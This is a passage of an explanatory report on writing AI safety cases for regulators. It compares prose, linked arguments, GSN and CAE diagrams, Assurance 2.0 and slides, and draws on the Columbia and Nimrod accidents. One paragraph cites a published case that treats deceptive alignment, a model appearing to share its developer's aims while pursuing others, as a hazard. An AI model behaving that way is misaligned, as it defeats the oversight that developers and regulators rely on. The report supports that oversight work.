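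Prose can show what depends on what if it states each dependency. For example, a safety case might claim that the released model will not enable a serious cyberattack, defined as one that causes more than $100 million of damage (Risk policy, edition 4, section 2). The model can enable such an attack only if it has the skill and the attacker gets past the safeguards, so the claim holds if either the model lacks the skill or the safeguards stop the attacker. The evidence for both comes from tests of the model as saved on 14 March, also known as "the March checkpoint" and "the pre-release model". That model completed 0 of 40 intrusion tasks (Evaluation report, edition 3, results table 6). The tasks cover every stage of an attack, and a model that fails at every stage is very unlikely to have the skill. The safeguards stopped 600 of 600 attempts to misuse the model (Safeguards report, edition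 2, results table 9). The outside team that made these attempts had a month and professional experience, so other attackers would probably fail too. Both arguments also depend on the assumption that the released model would behave the same way in these tests. The developer has not tested this, but assumes it because later training concerned only tone and formatting. If the assumption is wrong, both arguments lose their support.

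The first entry in the index shows that both legs of the argument depend on assumption A1. With the invented figures used earlier, A1 accounted for 84% of the chance that the whole argument fails. The prose version states the same assumption in a mildly worded sentence near the end.

The reviewer can also see that C1 still holds if only C2 fails. If the developer raises the damage figure in its policy, the reviewer can use the index to find the three claims to recheck. From the warrant for C2, the reviewer can ask specifically whether the forty tasks cover every stage of an attack. The regulator can count the tasks in results table 6 and dispute A1 by name in its letter to the developer.

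The linked version is more than twice as long, and somebody has to maintain it. Like any graph of an argument, it shows only the dependencies the author recorded. If the author had written the assumption twice, as A1 and A2, and named the checkpoint differently in each, the index would show two separate legs. That could mislead a reviewer more than the prose does, because an index looks like the result of a careful check.

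### How links affect readers

The evidence on whether links help comes from outside safety cases. The closest parallel is in software engineering, where trace links connect a requirement to the code that implements it. *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* reports a controlled experiment in which 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks, with trace links for half of the tasks and without them for the other half. With the links, people worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. Finding the code that a change affects is similar to finding the claims that a failed test affects, although judging a warrant is a different skill.

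Research on general reading is less encouraging. *Desafíos de la Comprensión Lectora Frente al Hipertexto en Adultos* (Fuentes Cuiñas, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of adults reading *hypertext*, meaning text with links between its parts. Some found that hypertext lowered comprehension. Readers with a good working memory or more knowledge of the subject tended to cope better, though the studies did not all agree. The result most relevant to checking is that readers who made more use of links to reach conflicting statements in other documents were more likely to notice the conflict. This is a correlation, and it may arise because careful readers click more links.

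*The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* (Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues, 2020) recorded the eye movements of people reading edited Wikipedia pages. When the links were only blue words that could not be clicked, they did not hinder careful reading. A separate group read pages with working links and answered 62% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 89% for the group that read static pages. The working links may not have caused the drop, because the researchers also changed the questions. The static-page group answered four questions after every page, while the working-link group answered one question after fewer than half of the pages.

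The finding about skimming is more worrying for safety cases. People normally look longer at rare words than at common ones, a sign that they are processing each word. When Fitzsimmons and colleagues asked people to skim, only linked words still showed this difference. With working links, several measurements showed the same pattern even in people trying to read carefully. In *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* (Jayes, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2022), people rated the sentences on such pages as less important when they had no links. The participants in both studies were mostly students with no stake in the content, so a professional inspector may read differently. Still, linking every test result but leaving the assumptions as plain text could draw a hurried reviewer's attention away from the assumptions.

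The number of links in a document may hinder readers less than the lack of a route through them. Madrid, Van Oostendorp and Puerta Melguizo (2009), in *The effects of the number of links and navigation support*, gave students a text about the brain, divided into 21 linked pages. Students who chose from eight links per page learned as much as those who chose from three. Students learned more when arrows marked the two links closest in meaning to the page they had just read. A developer could similarly mark a route through a safety case, for example from the top claim to the assumption that most of the argument depends on. But the developer would then be choosing what the regulator reads first, so the regulator should also use the index to find and trace a few items that the route leaves out.

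## What do argument diagrams add, and what do they hide?

A reviewer can see from a diagram that two lines of reasoning share an assumption, because their arrows meet at the same shape. In a linked argument, the reviewer has to consult an index to learn this. Engineers most often draw these diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Both notations come from older industries, and the following account of their strengths and weaknesses relies mostly on expert judgement from those industries.

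### How to read a GSN diagram

Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s. The basic notation has six shapes.

| Element | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report |
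| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, a limit on scope or a reference to a document |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for using a goal or strategy, or for wording it in a certain way |

The diagrams use two kinds of arrow. A solid-headed arrow means "supported by" and runs down from a claim to its support. A goal can point to another goal, a strategy or a solution, but a strategy can point only to goals. A hollow-headed arrow means "in the context of" and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. A small hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not yet developed that part of the argument.

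A justification applies only to the element that points to it, whereas context and assumptions also apply to the parts of the argument below. SCSC therefore tells authors to state or link a justification again wherever else they need it.

Here is the example of the two legs with a shared assumption, drawn in GSN. The top claim, C1 in the linked version, is labelled G1 here because GSN uses C for context.

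| Label | Element | Text | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The released model will not enable a serious cyberattack | S1, C1 |
| C1 | Context | "Serious" means more than $100 million of damage | None |
| S1 | Strategy | An attack needs both the skill and a way past the safeguards, so either barrier is enough | G2, G3 |
| G2 | Goal | The released model lacks the skill | G4, A1 |
| G3 | Goal | The released model's safeguards stop attackers | G5, A1 |
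| G4 | Goal | The 14 March model completed 0 of 40 intrusion tasks | Sn1 |
| G5 | Goal | The safeguards stopped 600 of 600 attempts to misuse the 14 March model | Sn2 |
| A1 | Assumption | The released model would behave like the 14 March model in these tests | None |
| Sn1 | Solution | Evaluation report, edition 3, results table 6 | None |
| Sn2 | Solution | Safeguards report, edition 2, results table 9 | None |

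A1 appears once, and a hollow arrow runs to it from each leg. If the author had linked it only to G1, GSN's rules would still have applied it to both legs, but a reader who didn't know that would see nothing connecting A1 to either set of tests.

The "either" is harder to draw. The arrows from S1 show G2 and G3 supporting G1 together, so the reader can learn only from the wording of S1 that one of them would be enough. A reviewer who traced a failure of G2 upward by the arrows alone would wrongly conclude that G1 had lost its support. GSN has a symbol for "one of these", but it is meant for reusable patterns, and authors normally have to resolve the choice before they deliver a case.

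The diagram also lacks the warrant between G4 and G2, that the forty tasks cover every stage of an attack. GSN has no shape reserved for warrants. A strategy usually names an approach, such as arguing over each hazard in turn, without explaining why it works. A justification could hold the warrant, but GSN allows no arrows out of a justification, so the author could not show evidence for it. The claim about the tasks could easily be wrong, so it would be better as another goal under G2, with its own evidence.

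### The same argument in CAE

The consultancy Adelard developed CAE, which has only three elements. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of how the claim is supported, and evidence as a reference to the supporting material. Definitions and limits on scope go inside the claim's text. Rushby points out that CAE's arrows run from the support to the claim, the opposite direction from GSN's. CAE diagrams also usually show claims as ovals, the shape that GSN uses for assumptions, so a reader who knows one notation can easily misread the other.

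In CAE, the top claim of the two-leg example would include the $100 million definition. An argument element beneath it would explain why either barrier is enough, with arrows coming in from the claims about skill and safeguards. Each of those claims would have its own argument element explaining why the test result supports it. The shared assumption would be an ordinary claim with an arrow to each of these lower argument elements.

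In a Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) diagram, an assumption would appear as a claim with nothing beneath it, which makes the case look unfinished. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) marks an assumption with the letter A, so the reader can see that the author chose to stop there. The CAE version may be more useful to a regulator, who is more likely to ask for evidence on seeing the gap.

Rushby also finds that CAE users put more weight on the justification for each step, which can be a long passage of text, while GSN users focus on the overall structure. But the argument element in CAE is optional. Adelard lets authors connect evidence directly to a claim when the approach is straightforward or the intended audience already understands it. A developer's specialists may well find a step straightforward when an inspector does not.

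### What a reviewer can see more easily

In a diagram, unsupported claims and unused evidence show up as missing arrows, and circular reasoning shows up as a loop. A reviewer should be able to find these problems quickly in a diagram with ten shapes.

A diagram can also make it easier to ask a precise question. SCSC's main example is similar to the control-system argument that Holloway rewrote as text. A reader can see from the diagram that the argument depends on the integrity levels of two protection systems, and ask whether those levels suit the hazards. SCSC expects such questions to improve debate between developers and assessors and shorten the time they need to agree. Experiments can test whether diagrams do improve understanding.

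GSN is practical enough for large engineering projects. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case that used it. That figure doesn't show that assessors found more faults in those safety cases than they would have in prose versions.

### What a tidy diagram can hide

A reader has to learn the shapes and two arrowheads to understand a GSN diagram. Large cases use additional symbols for reusable patterns, separate modules and links between them. Specialists have disagreed about even the basic symbols. Rushby wrote in 2015 that the exact meaning of GSN's context element was unclear and still under debate. If a developer and a regulator interpret that element differently, they may disagree, without realising it, about how much of the case a definition covers.

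A diagram also loses some of its advantage as the case grows. Authors split a large argument across pages and may divide it into modules for separate teams. If two teams draw the two legs and each adds its own oval for the checkpoint assumption, no arrow connects the ovals, and a reviewer can miss that both legs depend on the same assumption, just as in prose. GSN has a symbol for repeating an assumption from another module, but someone first has to notice that the two assumptions are the same.

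Labels can also add to the confusion. GSN requires them to be unique only within a module, so a large case may contain several claims called G2. An author who borrows a claim from another module also asserts that the claim's context is consistent with that of the argument borrowing it. Rushby was not convinced that GSN ensured this consistency, and he found no software that checked it.

The text inside the shapes is short, so authors tend to drop qualifications. In the linked version of the example, other attackers would "probably" fail too because the outside team had a month and professional experience, but G3 contains only "the released model's safeguards stop attackers". SCSC lists vagueness, ambiguity and oversimplification among the common errors in GSN, along with the opposite fault, the "essay in the box".

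The arrows also simplify the argument. An arrow from a mathematical proof looks the same as an arrow from forty tests that the developer ran in an afternoon. Both represent a claim that the evidence is sufficient, but the reader has to look elsewhere for the reason.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter method, built on CAE, that requires safety case authors to give those reasons. As Rushby did in 2015, they prefer deductive steps, in which the higher claim must be true if the lower claims are. In one of their examples, the claim that a software test process is sound rests on three lower claims: the method of judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the team tested the actual software. All three could be true and the process could still be unsound for another reason. The safety case author therefore has to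 add a *side claim* that nothing else could make the process unsound, and support it with evidence.

In the two-leg example, the author wants to move from "the 14 March model completed none of the forty tasks" to "the released model lacks the skill". A deductive step would need at least three side claims:

- The forty tasks cover every stage of an attack.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability.
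- The released model behaves like the 14 March model.

The linked and GSN versions both left out the second of these, and a reader could easily miss the omission. An author who had to make the step deductive would be more likely to notice it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, while a case is still in progress, software could add a side claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence under it. A regulator could search a draft for those words.

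Assurance 2.0 also asks authors to weigh their evidence against the opposite claim. Let *c* be the claim that the model lacks the skill, and *e* the result that it completed none of the forty tasks. The result should be likely if *c* is true and unlikely if *c* is false. One measure of this is:

[P(*e* given *c*) − P(*e* given not *c*)] ÷ [P(*e* given *c*) + P(*e* given not *c*)]

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that fits either claim equally well, and negative for evidence against *c*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unskilled model would fail all forty tasks with probability 0.95. If the testers made little effort, a skilled model might also fail them all with probability 0.50, and the measure would be 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 0.31. If the testers worked hard enough to reduce that probability to 0.05, the measure would be 0.90. The reported result would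 be 0 of 40 in both cases.

An example from Bloomfield and Rushby resembles the checkpoint problem. A method of judging test results is supported by evidence that it worked well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence zero weight until someone learns more about the changes, because it doesn't show how the method handles them. They generally recommend rating the probabilities as low, medium or high rather than with numbers. This avoids some of the problems that Graydon and Holloway found with numerical confidence scores, although two reviewers may still disagree about what counts as low.

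Authors also have to search for defeaters and record them in the case with their answers, much as engineers keep a hazard log. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false. The search can end when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Authors may leave some doubts open if they have examined and deliberately accepted them. This record gives a regulator a list of the doubts the developer considered and a chance to spot any it missed. But the developer could fill the list with weak objections that are easy to answer.

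These side claims, weights and defeaters make the case longer and its diagram more crowded. A deductive step can also give a false sense of certainty. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon considers an author who replaces "we looked for hazards adequately" with "we have identified all hazards". This makes the step deductive but only moves the uncertainty into the premise. The change still helps a regulator, who can now ask for evidence of one specific statement, but the developer of a new kind of AI system may be unable to provide any.

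### Would formal logic help?

If every step is deductive, a computer could in principle check the logic, and some researchers have proposed writing safety arguments in symbols for this reason. Graydon points out that people use "formal" in three senses. A notation can be formal because it has fixed rules about which elements connect, as GSN and CAE do. An argument can be formal because it uses symbols in place of words, or because its premises guarantee its conclusion. The last of these is the goal in Assurance 2.0, where arguments are written in ordinary language.

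Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed some kind of formal argument. Six of them claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in a conclusion, but none of the twenty gave substantial evidence of a benefit.

He illustrates the problem with a short program which states that banks are next to rivers, that Desert Bank is a bank, and that whatever is true of banks in general is true of each particular bank. The computer correctly derives from these that Desert Bank is next to a river, although it is a financial institution in a desert. A person sees that "bank" has two meanings, but the program handles only the symbol. An AI developer could make the same mistake with "the model" by testing a March checkpoint and drawing a conclusion about the released version.

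Graydon then looked at the mistakes that reviewers had actually found in three safety arguments. An earlier study by Greenwell and colleagues had identified 45:

| Mistake | Number found |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons for a claim | 16 |
| Ambiguous language | 10 |
| Leaving out key evidence | 5 |
| Irrelevant material that distracts from the argument | 5 |
| Generalising too quickly from a few examples | 4 |
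| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
| Assuming that a whole has the properties of its parts | 2 |

None of these is strictly a mistake of logical form, the only kind a proof checker can reliably find. For example, an author could enter a rule that a program meets its deadlines if it has passed a code review and its unit tests. The checker would accept the rule and everything that followed from it, even though neither the review nor the tests measure how fast the program runs.

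Three arguments are a small sample, and none came from an AI developer. Graydon also notes that nobody knew how often human reviewers miss errors of form, so automatic checks might still save them time. But he adds that fewer people could read a formal argument. Many managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors have never studied formal logic, and they can't challenge an argument they can't read. He proposed measuring how quickly and how well such readers understand formal and informal versions of the same case.

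His reasoning also applies to GSN's rules. Software that confirms every arrow in a diagram is legal has completed the second of Kelly's four review steps, but the regulator still has to judge whether the author has given the reasons and whether they are good.

### Better notation or better practice

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that engineers already have the notation they need and should use it better. He cites the Nimrod inquiry, which found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers". In his view, authors too often start by believing that the system is safe, collect support for that belief after the design is finished, and treat the case as paperwork, all habits that new notation would not change.

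Hawkins instead has the author look for challenges to each layer of the argument before adding the next. In his example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Context elements specify which pump the claim covers and define "routine use" and "adequately safe". The next layer has one claim for each of three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The author then asks how each claim could be false or poorly supported, and may change the argument or the pump. Independent reviewers examine the case later.

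He also divides the case into three kinds of argument. The *risk argument* explains how the developer controls each hazard, *confidence arguments* explain why the evidence is trustworthy, and *operational arguments* cover how people run the system. In the two-leg example, the outside team's experience would go into a confidence argument, with a marker on the main diagram pointing to it. This makes the main diagram shorter and clearer, but a regulator who read only that diagram would not learn how experienced the team was.

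Bloomfield and Rushby share Hawkins's concern about authors who look only for support, and both methods include a deliberate search for doubts. GSN has also had a way to draw challenges since its 2021 edition. In the version of GSN that fortiss, a German research institute, wrote for software, a defeater can challenge any element, including an assumption or a justification. Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with Hawkins mainly about whether authors need stricter rules for the argument itself. Stricter rules have one practical advantage for a regulator, because it can see whether a finished document includes a side claim, but not whether the authors stopped after each layer to look for problems, unless they recorded what they found.

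### Notation in frontier AI safety cases

When AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, described its safety case research in 2024, it listed "How much structure is ideal?" as an open question. It saw GSN and CAE as useful for incomplete arguments, and for arguments with a clear structure at the top and unstructured detail below. But it expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the notation. That seems right for questions such as whether forty tasks can reveal a model's full ability, though a diagram can still show the regulator how much of the case depends on the answer.

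CAE has been popular with AI researchers, and Google DeepMind used it for a published case. Feakins and colleagues criticise how some of this work uses the notation. In a CAE framework from Goemans and colleagues (2024), the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Adelard's rules allow this only when the step is straightforward or the audience already understands it, and the step from test results to "no risk" meets neither condition. A regulator could reasonably return such a case and ask for the missing argument.

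Feakins and colleagues also drew an alternative in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below covers two hazardous events, one involving the model's capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. Each event has separate branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment. A developer that had only tested its finished model would have to leave branches empty, and a reviewer would see this immediately.

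The diagram is an illustration, and its evidence comes from published research rather than tests on a particular system. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only two of many possible hazardous events. Controlling those two would not establish that the system avoids every catastrophe. Under Assurance 2.0, the author would have to add a side claim that there are no other hazardous events, or narrow the top goal.

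*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) presents reusable CAE templates based on a review of 112 studies, a few of which were not about AI. Many of the reviewed cases claimed that a system was "no worse than" another without establishing that the other system was safe. Authors often did not explain how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring after release.

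The templates address these gaps by requiring an author to name any comparison system or risk threshold, give criteria for judging the evidence, and list the changes that would require a new assessment. Lee and colleagues also provide four longer patterns for situations common in AI: risks that developers discover only through testing, comparisons where nobody knows the right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions based on a threshold. If developers adopted the same templates, a regulator would know where to look for these items in every safety case.

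However, a template can't make the content good. One sample argument from Lee and colleagues has two premises: the system follows the developer's safety framework, and no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks. The conclusion that the system poses no unacceptable risks follows from these premises, and the argument would look complete in a diagram. But the second premise assumes nearly everything the regulator needs to check.

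## What goes wrong when slides stand in for the written case?

A diagram or a linked argument can hold every claim and dependency in a safety case, even if it is tiring to read. A slide has room for only a headline and a few short lines, so an author who moves the case onto slides has to split the argument across them and cut most of the sentences. The best-documented examples are the losses of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, which come from aerospace rather than AI.

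Writers can easily cut words such as "because", "unless" and "only if" from slides, since a bullet point looks complete without them. The reader then has to guess whether one bullet supports another, limits it or just follows it. Michael Miller, a cognitive psychologist at the US National Defense University interviewed for *Missing the Point* (Harris, 2004), compared bullet points to a speaker's private notes, which make sense to nobody else on their own. The speaker supplies the reasoning aloud, so part of the argument is missing from the file that a regulator keeps.

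### The two-leg example on three slides

Here is how a developer might present the earlier cyberattack argument. The right-hand column is what the speaker says while showing each slide.

| Slide title | Bullets | Said aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk is low | Two layers of protection; model lacks attack skills; safeguards stop misuse | Either layer would be enough |
| Model lacks attack skills | March checkpoint: 0 of 40 intrusion tasks; all stages of an attack covered | A model that fails at every stage is very unlikely to have the skill |
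| Safeguards stop misuse | Pre-release model: 600 of 600 attempts stopped; outside team, one month; later training: tone and formatting only | We don't expect the later training to have changed any of these results |

The figures are accurate, and a regulator could check them against the reports. But both layers depend on the assumption that the released model behaves like the version from 14 March. The slides mention this assumption only in their last bullet, where it looks like a detail about the safeguards. The slide on attack skills doesn't mention it, although the forty tasks depend on it just as much. The two names for the same checkpoint are on different slides, so nobody sees them together. A reviewer could easily take the layers to be independent. In the earlier calculation, that mistake made the argument look nearly three times as reliable as it was.

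The speaker states the assumption aloud, so an alert official in the room could ask whether anyone has tested it. A colleague who opens the file a week later won't know to ask, because it doesn't mention the assumption. If the later training weakened the safeguards, the regulator will also struggle to prove what the developer told it.

The developer could fix this small example by giving the assumption its own slide. That would be much harder in a case with hundreds of claims and dozens of shared assumptions, because the developer would have to repeat each assumption on every slide that relies on it or expect the audience to remember it.

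### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to judge the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. They used Crater, a tool that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles, and found no threat to a safe return. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

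The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces a slide from the engineers' presentation, titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title meant that Crater had predicted more damage than the tests produced, so its errors seemed to be on the safe side. At the bottom of the slide, the engineers wrote that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database" and gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the test. Readers had to work out for themselves that the foam was 640 times as large as the test piece. Later analysis reduced this ratio to 400.

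The bottom lines are a defeater for the title. If Crater overestimates the damage from a 3-cubic-inch piece of foam, that is little reason to trust its estimate for a piece the size of a large cool box. The slide listed the two statements as separate items, whereas an engineer writing a paragraph would have had to connect them, perhaps with "but we do not know whether this applies to much larger pieces".

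The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale University specialist in the presentation of information. He counted six levels of hierarchy for eleven simple sentences. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings from a detectable effect in a test to enough damage to kill everyone. He suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. The board agreed that a senior manager could easily read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation".

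Harris describes this slide as pivotal in NASA executives' failure to understand the danger, but it is unclear how many of them saw it. According to the board's timeline, the engineers showed their slides to the Mission Evaluation Room, a technical support group. The Mission Management Team, which made the decisions, heard only a spoken summary from the group's manager, Don McCormack. Tufte notes that the slides also circulated by email, so some senior managers may have seen them. The table follows the engineers' doubts through 24 January.

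| Stage | Form | Doubts that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 a.m., Mission Evaluation Room | 40-minute briefing with slides | Where the foam hit; its size; the gap in the test data; one unfinished scenario |
| 8:00 a.m., Mission Management Team | About three minutes of discussion, without slides | Where the foam hit, its size and its angle; one unfinished scenario |
| 8:59 a.m., log entry | Short written summary | None; the entry recorded no apparent safety issue and likely tile repairs |
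| Official minutes of the 8:00 meeting | Written record | None; the minutes did not mention the foam at all |

McCormack told the managers that there was "a lot of uncertainty", but the transcript of his summary contains nothing about the test data. He called Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool". The chair, Linda Ham, asked whether the result meant only that some tiles would have to be replaced after landing, and he agreed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that nobody at the meeting asked a technical question or requested a technical paper. In its chapter on safety culture, the board explains that information generally gets "rolled-up" and simplified as it moves up a hierarchy.

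The slide made the most important doubt hard to see, and the spoken summary then left it out. A three-minute discussion of a technical paper might have left it out too. But the managers could have consulted the paper afterwards, and the engineers would have had room in it to explain what the gap in the test data meant.

The board saw the slide as part of NASA's "endemic use" of slides in place of technical papers, which it criticised. During the investigation, NASA officials repeatedly gave the board slides when it expected technical reports.

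### Slides as the engineering record

NASA appointed the Return to Flight Task Group to assess how well it had carried out the board's recommendations. Seven members added their own observations to the final report, including that the habit had continued. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, wrote that decisions and the reasons for them often existed only in slides or emails. Sometimes engineers defined a requirement in a presentation, managers approved it with a cover letter, and nobody ever transferred it to a formal document. When the group asked for data, NASA often sent slides without the supporting engineering documents.

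A requirement that exists only in a presentation may have no version number or history of changes, so an outside reviewer can't easily tell whether a later test used the same version. Asking for more evidence doesn't help if the reply is another summary.

Tufte treats the passage as stronger evidence than it is. On his website, he writes that "both review boards" concluded that slides were the wrong tool for engineering reports and presentations. But Harwood (2005), in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*, reports that only seven of the group's 26 members wrote the passage. Crippen and colleagues described it as a summary of cultural symptoms rather than a set of conclusions, and accepted that slides had a place in engineering meetings.

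Tufte reviewed 33 NASA slides that summarised work on the shuttle fuel tank's foam before a launch in 2006. He estimated that about ten slides' worth of space held no real content and that the rest would fit on a folded sheet of four pages. Many bullets described effects without causes, or actions without saying who took them. The main slides often left out units of measurement, although the back-up slides were better.

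He then asked whether the poor slides were a sign of poor engineering, or whether good engineers had presented their work badly. He couldn't tell from the presentation, but based on other public documents, he thought the decision to launch was reasonable. A regulator with only the slides might have rejected sound work or assumed that better evidence existed elsewhere.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaking from the aircraft Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan caught fire on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced its safety case for the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The extract names QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as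 the independent adviser.

Slides played a part in the failure of the Nimrod safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that the supposedly completed case was handed over and signed off in a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. BAE Systems had not closed off or properly mitigated 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

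In 2004, BAE Systems gave ministry officials and QinetiQ a "misleading impression" of its assessment of the hot pipes, according to *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a news report on the inquiry. The inquiry found that the company "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazards". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the ministry also accepted the case with little review or challenge, and quotes the inquiry's regret that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked "some intelligent questions".

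Unlike the NASA engineers who kept their reasoning only in slides, BAE Systems had produced extensive documentation, but the ministry could accept the case at a presentation without testing its contents. A one-page table of hazards, with a column marking those still open, would have shown that the case was incomplete, as would a single slide that reported the open hazards honestly.

Haddon-Cave was at least as critical of long written cases as of slides. He complained that documents were padded to justify invoices and give a reassuring "thud factor", that GSN diagrams were several yards long, and that minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. His review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would not start by assuming that the aircraft was safe. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single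 register of risks. He wanted cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite (SHAPED), and each of these qualities would correct a fault he had seen in military safety cases.

| Principle | Fault it answers |
|---|---|
| Succinct | Long, repetitive documents |
| Home-grown | Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft |
| Accessible | Cases that front-line staff could not readily consult |
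| Proportionate | Costs out of proportion to the risks |
| Easy to understand | Obscure language |
| Document-lite | Large amounts of paper that nobody used |

The *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) recommended discouraging the widespread use of PowerPoint because it led audiences to watch rather than think. Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

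Haddon-Cave wanted a safety case to show its workings on the outside, like the pipes of the Pompidou Centre in Paris. Bullet points tend to leave the workings out, even when a slide deck seems to meet several of the SHAPED principles by being short, light on documents and easy to follow. He cites a better way to keep a case short, from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Cullen thought a safety case could leave out some details of a risk assessment as long as it identified the methods and where to find the details, which a linked argument can do.

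### How much did the medium matter?

Some people think slides get too much blame. Annetta Cheek, who promoted plain language at the US Federal Aviation Administration, told Harris that people who read their slides aloud are poor speakers and would read from note cards if they had no slides.

The Columbia investigation strongly supports this view. Managers refused the engineers' request for images of the wing, so the engineers had to try to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this the reverse of how a safe organisation works. The Boeing team that ran Crater was new to the job, and this was its first mission without guidance from more experienced colleagues. Its briefing dealt mainly with the tiles, but the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, which even a perfectly written paper on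 the tiles would not have covered.

Writing in full sentences did not prevent similar failures. On 26 January, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the damage assessment team, emailed managers about the last unfinished scenario. He wrote in clear prose and correctly pointed out that Ham might have thought the analysis was complete. But he concluded that there was no safety issue, and he did not mention how far the foam was outside Crater's test data. Worried engineers at another NASA centre wrote emails about the foam strike that never reached the Mission Management Team. Two years later, Crippen and colleagues criticised a document on the risks of returning to flight for listing risks as "accepted" without a rationale.

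Haddon-Cave found twelve organisational parallels between the Nimrod and Columbia accidents, and "PowerPoint engineering" was only one of them. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he blamed the Nimrod accident on a failure of leadership, culture and priorities. Managers at the ministry responsible for the aircraft were under pressure to cut output costs by 20% in five years, according to *The Nimrod Review*.

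These organisational failures probably did more than slides to cause both accidents. A regulator can't do much about a developer's culture before the next release, but it can refuse to accept slides as a safety case. Insisting on a written document may also improve the analysis. Ralph Roe, who directed a safety centre that NASA set up after Columbia, told Harris that writing things out in long form adds rigour and leads to a better product.

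Neither accident shows how the same managers would have responded to a written paper. Miller told Harris that people who see a presentation again years later can usually recognise the slides but often can't recall what was on them. Harris gives the example of President George W. Bush, who two years after a briefing on military options for Iraq remembered the "little starbursts" on a chart but not much of the detail. These are an expert's observation and an anecdote, and both concern memory rather than checking. A controlled comparison would give some reviewers a written case and others a slide presentation with the same evidence, then count how many in each group found a hidden shared assumption. A third group would need to receive the slides without the speaker, because a regulator often has to work from the file alone.

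### What slides are good for

Even the critics at NASA saw a use for slides. Crippen and colleagues accepted them as talking points and for showing limited data to a group, and Roe thought they suited briefings and status reports if a full technical report was available to back them up. In a safety review, a developer could use slides to introduce a long case to officials who have not yet read it, or to keep everyone at a hearing looking at the same claim.

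A printed table may work better than slides when a meeting has to compare many risks. Tufte advised NASA to replace its slides on shuttle risks with a large sheet that ranked the risks and gave the background to each estimate. People could then look back and forth between the risks instead of waiting for the next slide.

A regulator could allow slides at a hearing on four conditions:

- The developer files the written case first, early enough for the reviewers to read it.
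- Every claim on a slide carries its identifier from the written case, and any qualification that could change the decision stays beside it.
- The developer adds any new argument or evidence from the hearing to the written case.
- The regulator bases its decision on the written case and cites it by edition.

The most useful slide for the cyberattack example is missing from the set of three. Its title could be "Both layers depend on an untested assumption". Under it, the developer would state assumption A1, that the released model behaves like the 14 March model, and list the two sets of tests that rely on it. The officials could then spend the hearing asking why nobody had rerun a sample of the tests on the released model.

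## What have experiments found about text, tables and diagrams?

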